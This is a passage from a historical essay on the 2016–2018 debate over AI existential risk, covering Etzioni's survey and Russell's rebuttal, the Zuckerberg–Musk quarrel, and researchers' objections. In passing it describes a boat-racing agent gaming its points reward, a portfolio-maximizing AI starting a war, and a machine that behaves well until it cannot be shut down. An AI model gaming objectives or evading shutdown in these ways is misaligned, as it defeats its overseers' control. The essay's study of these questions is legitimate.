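| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported these results in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, an article for MIT Technology Review. He combined the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" with the 20 who chose "never", and wrote that for these 74 of 80 fellows, or 92.5 percent, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Someone with the opposite aim could combine the same 54 with the 6 who expected it sooner, and report that 60 of 80 experts, or 75 percent, expect superintelligence.

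Both sums are correct and differ only in how they count the 54 people who chose the middle answer, which covers any date from 2042 onward. One of the fellows wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have had to choose the same answer.

Müller and Bostrom had asked for probabilities, but Etzioni's fellows could give only one date, presumably their best guess. A fellow who thought there was a 40 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041 and an even chance by 2050 would have picked "more than 25 years" and been counted in the 92.5 percent. Yet most people would call a 40 percent chance within 25 years an excellent reason to prepare. The results don't distinguish any of the 54 who thought the chance was zero from any who thought it was considerable.

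The survey still shows that leading researchers in 2016 did not think superintelligence was just around the corner. Nobody who replied expected it by 2026, and few expected it by 2041. The survey also counts against Etzioni's own essay. Six senior researchers, about one in 13 of those who replied, expected that by 2041 there would be something at least as demanding as the "full artificial intelligence" he had called far less likely than a fatal asteroid.

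Twenty fellows answered "never," which is also more than one would expect from the earlier survey. Only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent, and 16.5 percent said it would never reach 90 percent. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, which explains some of the gap, but the fellows may also have been more skeptical. Another 113 fellows did not reply, and their views could have shifted the result either way.

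Etzioni's suspicion that Müller and Bostrom's survey leaned toward early dates gained some support the next year. In January and February 2017, Walsh used their definition of HLMI to survey 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists, at least two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news website, who were mostly not experts, and their median was 2039. Müller and Bostrom's full sample had answered much like these readers, though its most-cited authors, with a median of 2050, were closer to Walsh's experts than the full sample was.

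Walsh thought Etzioni's results were hard to compare with the earlier ones because the question was ambiguous and the answers were coarse. If the fellows took the question to mean the date by which they would be 90 percent sure, he wrote, the results of the two surveys look similar.

People who worried about AI risk had little confidence in such polls either. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that researchers were the right people to ask, arguing that skill at baking cakes does not make someone good at predicting the future of the cake industry. Another answered that no better experts existed for a subject this difficult. Bostrom expected the polls to be fairly inaccurate and concluded from them only that human-level AI deserved attention. Etzioni conceded that surveys, including his own, have "limited scientific value"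 and are sensitive to wording and to the choice of respondents, but he defended his by pointing out that Bostrom had used one too.

### The reply

Dafoe, then at Yale, and Russell first objected that Etzioni's questionnaire did not mention threats, harm or risk. Etzioni's article carried the claim, under its headline, that few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity. But the survey could not show how many fellows were worried. Etzioni had inferred their views on danger from when they expected superintelligence.

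Magazine editors often write headlines, so Etzioni may not have chosen this one, but he kept it in the list of articles on his University of Washington page. The magazine's later, softer version, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, is unsupported in the same way. The article itself is more careful than the headlines, and near the end Etzioni lists "the potential risk of superintelligence" among valid concerns about AI.

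Russell himself was the best evidence against Etzioni's inference. He had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the world's best-known advocates of work on AI risk among the 54 experts who supposedly saw no threat. Bostrom also leaned toward later dates and would have been in the same group if he had been a fellow.

Russell's case shows that a person can expect superintelligence late and still worry about it, but not how common that combination was. He may have been nearly alone among the 54, or half of them may have agreed with him. Etzioni named several well-known respondents, including the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks, and Russell's co-author Peter Norvig. He did not say how any of them had answered, so their names add to the survey's prestige but don't help readers interpret its results.

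Dafoe and Russell then asked why a catastrophe should stop mattering because it is more than 25 years away. By that reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change and scold anyone who mentions them. The comparison is imperfect, since scientists could already measure warming but not the approach of superintelligence. Still, it shows that Etzioni needed a further premise to get from "not for 25 years" to "not a threat", such as that no useful work could begin yet or that 25 years would be plenty of time. Ng had at least argued that nothing productive could be done, but Etzioni's article contains no argument of that kind.

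Etzioni was more forthcoming in an interview that year, quoted in Carmichael's *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (2016), where he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. This is close to Russell's position, except that Russell's concern was never malevolence. They still disagreed about how urgent the matter was, and a survey of dates could not settle that disagreement.

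Dafoe and Russell also defended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Etzioni had presented the survey as the main source of data in more than 300 pages of "philosophical arguments, fables, and metaphors", as if the book's case depended on it. They answered that the book was influential because it explained why superintelligent AI might do great harm and why people should start on the problem well in advance, and that this argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The opening chapter supports their reading. In it, Bostrom makes fun of forecasters who always put human-level AI about 20 years away, near enough to attract attention and far enough off to protect their reputations. He thought an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious study even if it had only a "moderately small probability".

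But that is still a claim about probability, and expert opinion was almost the only evidence on it. It was fair of Etzioni to ask whether Bostrom's survey was any good, even though his own was too crude to replace it.

Etzioni had ended his article by saying that gloomy predictions often ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense. They argued that nuclear engineers can study meltdowns without ignoring the benefits of electricity, and that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI. They were right, because a technology's benefits are a reason to make it safe. In 2014 Etzioni had raised a different and better concern, that frightened people would restrict AI and lose its benefits. But neither Bostrom's book nor Russell's research agenda depended on stopping AI research.

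The reply's summary of the earlier survey is also weak. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom invited 100 researchers and 29 responded, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The survey paper also doesn't give the share who answered 15 percent or more. It gives averages, which for this group add up to 21 percent (13 for "on balance bad" and 8 for "extremely bad").

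An average of 21 percent is compatible with their claim but does not establish it. Ten people who answered 60 percent and 19 who answered 1 percent would produce the same average, with only about a third of the group above the threshold. Müller and Bostrom put the individual answers on a website, so Dafoe and Russell may have calculated the share from those. The paper supports a weaker claim, that 29 highly cited researchers on average gave a bad outcome a probability of about one in five and an existential catastrophe about one in twelve.

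Dafoe and Russell's other check on the numbers holds up better. They wrote that more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even a 50 percent chance of HLMI more than 25 years away, so it was unsurprising that most fellows said the same of superintelligence. The overall median was 2040, 27 or 28 years after people answered in 2012 and 2013. That was only 24 years after Etzioni's 2016 survey, but superintelligence was expected to come later than HLMI, and the most-cited authors had said 2050 for HLMI alone. The dates in the two surveys were therefore mostly compatible, although Etzioni had presented his results as a correction to Bostrom's.

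### Etzioni's response

MIT Technology Review printed a short response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, below the reply. The response is friendly and lists three things he thought everyone agreed on.

Etzioni began with an apology. His article had quoted a fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". Dafoe and Russell had accused Etzioni of a personal attack. He now said that he should not have quoted the comment and had not meant to endorse it, and that Bostrom had accepted his apology by email. Hostility to the warnings was not directed only at celebrities, since at least one elected fellow felt this strongly about Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher.

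Etzioni also said that he and his critics all wanted scientists to assess claims about AI risk with data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". His critics, however, had written that he had data only on when superintelligence might arrive, not on its risks.

The last point of agreement was that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Dafoe and Russell had complained about reports of spontaneously malevolent machines, and Etzioni's article had opened with alarming headlines, which he said comments by Musk and Hawking had fueled. But BioEdge, a bioethics news site, introduced Etzioni's own survey results in a similarly alarming way, asking readers whether they would live long enough to be "enslaved" by superintelligent AI. Etzioni wrote that a recent White House report had eased his concern about the media somewhat. On the remaining differences he said only that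 "time will tell", and he did not explain why he had counted Russell among the unworried.

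## The quarrel between Zuckerberg and Musk

While Etzioni and Russell argued about a survey, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were having a much cruder version of the same dispute. They had been disagreeing since 2014, at first in private. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

### From a dinner to a public argument

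On 19 November 2014, less than a month after Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon, Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Metz (2018) revealed the dinner in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Zuckerberg thought Musk was alarmist, and two top researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives joined them to help change Musk's mind. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who ran the laboratory, was one of the guests and remembered Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so LeCun is the only named witness.

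A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun and asked for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Musk feared machines more intelligent than people, and a self-driving car is nowhere near that, so the request did not contradict his warnings. It suggests that he did not want to stop AI research in general.

LeCun partly agreed with those who warned about AI. *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014) quotes him as saying that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". He also told Reddit users that machines able to threaten humanity were very far off, but that people had to take the problem seriously. About two months after the dinner, he signed the open letter that Russell had drafted. The Future of Life Institute also lists Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, as a signatory.

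Zuckerberg made his disagreement public in February 2016, in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. He described Musk's reaction as somewhat hysterical. In a passage that Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* quotes, he said that machines serve people by default and would keep doing so "unless we really mess something up". He compared people who worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with safety afterwards, and that if they had put safety first, "no one would ever have built a plane".

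At the Mobile World Congress, a trade show held the same month, Zuckerberg said that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) reports that he described most current AI as pattern recognition, which could keep a car in its lane. He spent part of that year programming an assistant, Jarvis, to run his house, and the experience seems to have confirmed his view. In December he wrote that nobody knew how to make a computer apply an idea from one domain to a completely different one, Fortune (2016) reported.

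### July 2017

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought robots would do everything better than people, but he first raised what he considered a larger problem. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*.

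Musk's case for regulation was mainly about timing. Normally, he said, many bad things happen, the public protests, and years later the government sets up an agency over companies' opposition. He thought society could withstand that delay with car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs because they harmed only some of its members, but that AI could harm all of them, and "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation it is too late".

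Musk also argued that companies would not slow down by themselves. A company that stayed out of AI would risk being crushed by a competitor that didn't, and shareholders would ask why it wasn't moving faster. He said only a regulator could make every team pause at once to check that its work was safe.

Musk was much vaguer about how AI would do the damage. He mentioned robots killing people in the street, and he appealed to his own "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", which the governors could not check. But according to *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017), he also gave them a scenario like one he had described in a Werner Herzog documentary. In the film version, an investor tells an AI only to maximize the value of a portfolio, and it buys defense shares and starts a war. This is a simple example of Russell's argument. Several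 researchers criticized the speech.

Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered questions live on Facebook while smoking meat in his backyard. International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* records that one viewer brought up Musk's fear of AI and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Without naming Musk, Zuckerberg replied that he was "really optimistic" and did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called this "pretty irresponsible".

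Zuckerberg objected to alarm about AI because he thought it could deprive people of the technology's benefits. Axios (2017) reported that he expected a great many improvements to people's lives within five to ten years. He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* adds that he did not see how some people could do that "in good conscience". But Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*, also quotes him as telling viewers that people need to be careful about what they build and how it will be used.

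Musk answered on Twitter early on Tuesday 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user suggested that he win over skeptics with a well-argued, well-written blog post, Musk replied that a movie was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

That evening Zuckerberg posted again about what deep learning could do for healthcare and self-driving cars, and he mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian read this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. If it was, it was a weak answer, because the award was for computer vision research, and being good at that gives nobody much insight into superintelligence.

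Musk restated his request more modestly on a Tesla earnings call on 2 August. He said the government should first have "insight" into what was going on and only then decide which rules were appropriate. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full, including his denial that he wanted to stop AI development and his acknowledgment of its "great benefits".

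### Benefits now and precautions for later

Both men used aviation as an example and largely agreed about its history. Zuckerberg said safety came after the planes. Musk said regulators usually arrive after the accidents, and added that hardly anyone would now want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration. They disagreed about whether people could learn to make AI safe in the same way.

When a plane crashes, investigators can look for the fault and make later planes safer. In a forum thread about Zuckerberg's 2016 interview, *Scary Mark Zuckerberg interview on AI risks where the Facebook founder says*, one reader replied that this would not work if a single crash could exterminate humanity. The reader preferred a comparison with the scientists who considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, since they could not find out by trying it. Another participant worried that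 people can easily make up a metaphor to match any future they like, which is a fair criticism of both comparisons. Zuckerberg's aviation history is a good guide if AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, because regulators can learn from the small failures, but it is a terrible guide if the first serious failure is final. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk gave much evidence on this point.

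Zuckerberg was right that delaying AI can lead to deaths it would have prevented, and that those deaths matter. Suppose AI in cars and hospitals would save 500,000 lives a year, and a rule delays it for two years. A million people would die as a result. In a world of 7.5 billion people, the rule would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 7,500 to save as many lives on average, and by less if future generations count too. The figures are invented, but they show why the example of safer cars does little to persuade people who take extinction seriously.

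In his speech, Musk gave no reason to think that a regulator in 2017, with no superintelligent machine to inspect and no agreed test for safety, could have lowered the risk of extinction by even one in 7,500. A rule that delayed self-driving cars without lowering that risk would be a loss.

But a rule about superintelligence does not have to delay the cars. Zuckerberg himself had said that current AI, including the kind in cars, was pattern recognition, and that nobody understood general intelligence. A government could regulate attempts to build general intelligence and leave the rest alone, so he was wrong to treat a warning about superintelligence as an argument against the cars. He had some excuse, because Musk had asked for regulators to slow down "all the teams in the game" without saying which kind of AI he meant. The August proposal is a good deal less than Musk had asked for in July,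 and it is much harder to object to on Zuckerberg's grounds, since officials can find out what companies are doing without delaying any cars.

### What each man stood to gain

Zuckerberg had a financial reason to want the public calm about AI. Facebook was among Silicon Valley's largest investors in the technology, according to AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). It used AI to choose what appeared in people's news feeds, filter spam and recognize faces, and it was encouraging businesses to build chatbots for Messenger. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI*, a 2016 article for investors, said the last thing Facebook needed was for regulators to clamp down on these products.

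It is harder to tell which position served Musk's interests. Tesla depended on progress in machine learning for its self-driving features, so a general slowdown could have hurt it. On another earnings call, in 2018, he made an argument close to Zuckerberg's, scolding the news media for not focusing on the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. But he had also co-founded OpenAI, a young laboratory that might have used a pause to catch up with its rivals. And he owned Neuralink, a start-up that aimed to connect brains directly to computers. Its product would appeal more to people who shared his fear that even a benign superintelligence would leave them "like a house cat". Musk's warnings began before either OpenAI or Neuralink existed, however, so these interests could hardly have been his original motive.

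AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) points out that before Musk asked the governors for AI regulation, he asked some of them to lift bans on Tesla selling cars directly to customers. That request was self-interested, but it was consistent with his call for AI regulation, since someone can oppose restrictions on car sales and still want rules for machines that might end civilization.

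### LeCun and Hassabis

Zuckerberg and Musk were a poor guide to what researchers thought about AI's dangers, although according to a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) they "personify broadly the two sides" of the debate. Both were chief executives who employed researchers but were not researchers themselves, and their exchange contained almost no technical argument. LeCun and Hassabis, who ran two of the leading laboratories, are better guides, though each also worked for a company with a lot invested in AI.

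LeCun wrote on Facebook in February 2016 that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and, if it could happen at all, decades away. He thought it would take "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Muehlhauser (2016) answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that the people worried about AI risk did not expect a catastrophe soon or malevolent machines, a point he had also made in 2014.

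This does not refute LeCun's better argument, that competent engineers build in safeguards. Metz gives an example against it. OpenAI trained a system to collect points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles, colliding with walls and ramming other boats. Its designers were competent, but they had trained it to collect points when they wanted it to race. They also found the fault in a game, where it did no harm, so the example supports LeCun as well if later engineers can find such faults without harm.

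In a part of the same post labeled as not really serious, LeCun suggested that people could defend themselves with a specialized AI built only to destroy the dangerous one. Muehlhauser took this as a joke and did not challenge it. But LeCun repeated the suggestion in a question-and-answer session on Quora, where he compared the defender to a virus that kills a more intelligent human. He said the defender would win if both machines had the same computing power. The plan would also work only if the defender were ready in time and engineers gave a very powerful machine exactly the right objective, which is the problem Russell had started from.

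City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reports other remarks from that session. LeCun did not rule out a catastrophe, but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He also said that machines would have no reason to want to dominate anyone, an objection that MIRI had answered in 2014 with its example of a pi-calculating machine.

In April 2017, Castellanos reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that LeCun still thought human-level machines were decades away. That year LeCun also expressed faith in the "checks and balances built into society", according to The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*. Government regulation is one of those checks, so this view is fairly compatible with what Musk requested in August. LeCun has since become blunter, calling existential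 fears "preposterous", according to Time's *Yann LeCun*.

Even a leading expert like LeCun could misjudge the state of the field. In January 2016 he said that a machine able to beat a professional at Go was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later DeepMind announced AlphaGo, which had already beaten the European champion five games to none.

Hassabis, whose laboratory built AlphaGo, said in 2017 that he had rebuked Gates and Musk for their comments, and that it was not "very helpful" for people who were brilliant in their own domains to talk about something they knew little about, according to International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*. The next year he told Metz that Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme. He thought that the threat had not arrived but that researchers should "use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare". Hassabis objected to Musk's comments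 but shared much of his concern, so a researcher's irritation with Musk is weak evidence that the researcher dismissed AI risk.

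## Two objections from researchers: the warners are outsiders, and they distract

Many researchers shared Hassabis's irritation with brilliant people who talked about a field they did not work in. In the days after Musk's speech to the governors in July 2017, reporters collected several versions of this complaint, along with a second one, that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Neither complaint directly addresses Russell's argument, because outsiders can be right and even a true warning can do harm by crowding out other concerns.

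### "They don't work in artificial intelligence themselves"

The best-known wording of the outsider objection comes from Rodney Brooks, who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory for ten years. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that two days after Musk's speech, Brooks told an audience at MIT that the people giving such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said people in the field knew how hard it was to get anything to work "at product level". In a TechCrunch interview published that week, partly reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, he gave Hawking and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, as examples of such outsiders.

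Brooks also thought outsiders went wrong by judging machines' abilities the way they judge people's. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what else that person can do. A stranger who gives clear directions in our own language can probably also explain how to pay for the bus. Brooks had argued in 2015 that such guesses fail for machines, and he told WBUR (2016) that a program that beats every chess grandmaster can only pick out the best move and cannot coach other players as a grandmaster can. In an essay dated 2 September 2017, Brooks (2017) added the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can describe the picture can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play, but the image-labeling software of the time could describe the picture without being able to answer either question.

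This was an accurate account of AI in 2017, and it probably explains a lot of excited news coverage, but it explains the warnings less well. Brooks told TechCrunch that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from AlphaGo's victories, but Musk and Hawking gave their warnings in 2014, more than a year before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Bostrom's book was about machines that nobody had built yet. When the TechCrunch interviewer said Musk's point was that AI was going to be smart, Brooks replied that a regulation either changes something now or has no purpose, and asked which behavior Musk wanted to change. That was a good question about policy, but it did not address the interviewer's point.

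The gap Brooks described has also narrowed greatly. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI systems now write and correct long programs, and they can answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks claimed only that people were "far, far further away" from understanding how to build human-level AI than many pundits said, not that it was impossible. He knew the systems of his day very well but underestimated how quickly they would improve.

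Others at the MIT event agreed with Brooks. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said the real worry was needlessly stoking fear about a dystopian future. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." In Axios's account, Brady gave no reason for this claim, even though it was the point in dispute.

John Giannandrea, the head of search and AI at Google, criticized the hype about AI at a San Francisco conference on 19 September 2017. He called the leap to talk of superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*. He took care not to name Musk. Like Giannandrea, the founders of DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, worked in AI. They had signed the Future of Life Institute's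 open letter and had made an AI ethics board one of their conditions for joining Google.

The law professor Ryan Calo took up the objection in an essay on AI policy. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* quotes an early version from August 2017, in which he wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who possess no formal training in the field". In the published version, Calo changed this to people "who lack work experience in the field" and wrote that "some" found this significant. He also conceded that he had attended several events where established computer scientists offered some version of the doomsday scenario. A footnote names Russell as one of a "handful" of AI experts who worried aloud. These changes made the objection more accurate but weaker, because Calo now acknowledged exceptions.

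### The debate in Palm Springs

The argument was still going in March 2018, when Brooks debated the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris at a private conference that Amazon and Jeff Bezos held in Palm Springs, California. Metz obtained a recording. Harris said that countries and companies were in an arms race that might not leave researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks answered, "This is something you have made up," and suggested that nobody could prove Harris's argument right or wrong. Harris replied that this made no sense.

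When the moderator asked for questions, Oren Etzioni went up on stage, with Brooks urging him on, and criticized Harris for three minutes. Etzioni said that AI was far too limited to justify spending so much time on superintelligence. He said that the people who agreed with Musk were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of starting to worry now was "very much a fringe argument".

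Brooks had a fair complaint about untestable claims. He wrote that when he doubted predictions about superintelligence, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He replied that this "is not an argument". If an imaginary machine can have any power a scenario needs, no evidence will count against the scenario. But in 2018 nobody could test Brooks's own claim that human-level AI was very far off, either. Harris's claim about the arms race was easier to check than most, since anyone could watch whether companies and governments hurried and cut back on safety work to do so.

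### Which expertise matters

Whether AI might cause a catastrophe involves several questions, and building AI systems prepares someone to answer only some of them. Practitioners know best what current systems can do and what is holding them back. They are less reliable about dates. LeCun misjudged Go, and so did other top researchers, who according to Metz had thought it was still a decade away. How a very capable machine would pursue a faulty objective is a question about goals and incentives, which an economist or a philosopher may understand as well as an engineer does. Political scientists can say more than engineers about whether competing companies would take enough care. Calo, whose own field is policy, said that how much attention to give a remote but dire threat is "a difficult question of policy".

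The difficulty of making a product does not entirely support Brooks either. If AI rarely works as its designers intend, useful machines will take longer to arrive, which is reassuring. But the same difficulty suggests that designers will often fail to give a machine the objective they had in mind. A system can also do damage long before it is reliable enough to sell.

Brooks's expertise is more valuable where he uses it in an argument, because he draws on details few philosophers would have known. In his essay he pointed out that factories still ran on a kind of controller introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and that Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them. Rewiring a production line takes consultants and tradespeople weeks. He expected people to be worrying about physical wiring for decades, so he called it a "nutty fantasy" that an AI told to make paper clips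 would take over the world's resources to make more. But he also wrote that the cost of deploying new software is very close to zero, and a program could do damage over the internet without anyone rewiring a factory.

He also thought superintelligence would not take people by surprise. Before any machine wanted to destroy humanity, there would be less intelligent belligerent machines, before those "really grumpy" ones, and earlier still, merely annoying ones. People would adjust both the machines and the world along the way. Gradual progress would certainly help, but not against the machine Alexander feared, which behaves well only until people can no longer shut it down.

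Brooks responded to the problem of faulty objectives by arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Calo likewise found it implausible that a machine could be both primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal and advanced enough to defeat all of humanity. Both assumed, without giving a reason, that a machine that understood what people wanted would also act on it, which Russell's argument contradicts. Brooks had a stronger case when he doubted that anyone could prove mathematically that a large AI system was safe, since large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was secure against hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them.

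In the same passage Brooks blamed the idea of misaligned values on researchers who had found an interesting problem and used their "well known voices" to promote it as urgent. He singled out an author who wanted mathematical proof that an AI system's goals matched people's. He left the author unnamed out of generosity, but the description fits Russell. So Brooks was criticizing AI researchers for their warnings less than two months after saying that the warners did not work in AI.

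### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander had already collected counterexamples in May 2015. The post on Slate Star Codex that complained about one-sided articles also lists ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Alexander included only full professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry, and each had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is the point at which machines that improve themselves leave human intelligence behind.)

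Some of the people on the list were as eminent as any of the skeptics. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes and said such machines "will not be under our control". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s, after which the risks would "start to become practically important". Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory made some of the most advanced neural networks, said Russell's concerns seemed reasonable.

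The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because its "and/or" wording covers people who expected a singularity without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines would end human dominance by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. In the passage Alexander quotes, Marcus Hutter describes a society of competing artificial minds in which an individual life suddenly loses value, but he does not say this would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps seven or eight of the ten had clearly expressed worry about the outcome.

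Seven or eight names are enough to refute the claim that nobody who warned about AI worked in it, but not Etzioni's claim that the worry was a fringe view, since almost any opinion has a few supporters in a field of thousands. Russell offered some evidence that the list was too short, reporting that senior people who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field had to take the issue very seriously. But he gave no names or numbers, and a campaigner is likely to hear from people who agree with him.

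One of Alexander's readers objected that even the experts on the list were poor evidence, because people who are optimistic about intelligent machines are more likely to go into AI. The reader compared them to astrophysicists who keep expecting to find microbes on Mars. Alexander replied that a person may distrust AI researchers as biased or distrust everyone else as ignorant, but that anyone who does both has nobody left to trust. Another reader correctly answered that both groups might be untrustworthy. If so, counting experts would settle very little, and people would have to examine the argument itself.

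Alexander also recalled that the objection had changed. Around 2007, he wrote, people told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in AI risk. By his account, the subject became harder to laugh off once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken, and people then objected that no real experts believed in it.

### Harms already here

The complaint about distraction came partly from the same people. Etzioni told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that Musk's "obsession" with extinction distracted from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He also opposed the regulator Musk proposed, saying that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Six weeks later, Etzioni published an opinion piece in the New York Times, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. In his essay, Brooks praised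 it for proposing rules on the use of AI, whereas Musk and others had wanted to regulate research.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called Musk's remarks alarmist in the same article but agreed that governments should start regulating AI immediately. He wanted them to regulate "the stupid AI we have today", citing biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, threats to privacy and the distortion of political debate. He also hoped governments would break up some of the technology giants within twenty years. Walsh was not worried about superintelligence, partly because most of the researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, and partly because he expected the "healthy research community" working on the problem to have found the right safeguards by then. The warnings had called for this research, and Musk had funded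 some of it.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* that people worried computers would get too smart and take over the world, but the real problem was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". He responded to Musk's speech by tweeting "sigh", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. He told Wired that many researchers had tried without success to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers, and that the governors would do better to look at how AI was concentrating market power in a few large companies.

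Wired also interviewed two other people about the speech, Calo and Iyad Rahwan, who studied AI and society at MIT. Calo thought a focus on extinction distracted people from AI's benefits as well as its present harms. Rahwan did not deny that Musk's nightmares might come true one day, but he thought rules for present problems were the most practical preparation, because governments could later build on them to deal with less predictable machines. His view about where to start is compatible with all of Russell's argument.

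Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made the fullest case that the warnings were a distraction. In her June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that warnings by people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from the discrimination being built into systems that affected people at work, at home and in court. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat might well be an artificial predator, but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". Like Brooks, Crawford objected to the people giving the warnings, but her objection was that they had too little to fear from existing AI, whereas his was that they knew too little about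 the technology.

That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) gave evidence of such harms in the journal Nature. They cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Chicago police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that using it made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime.

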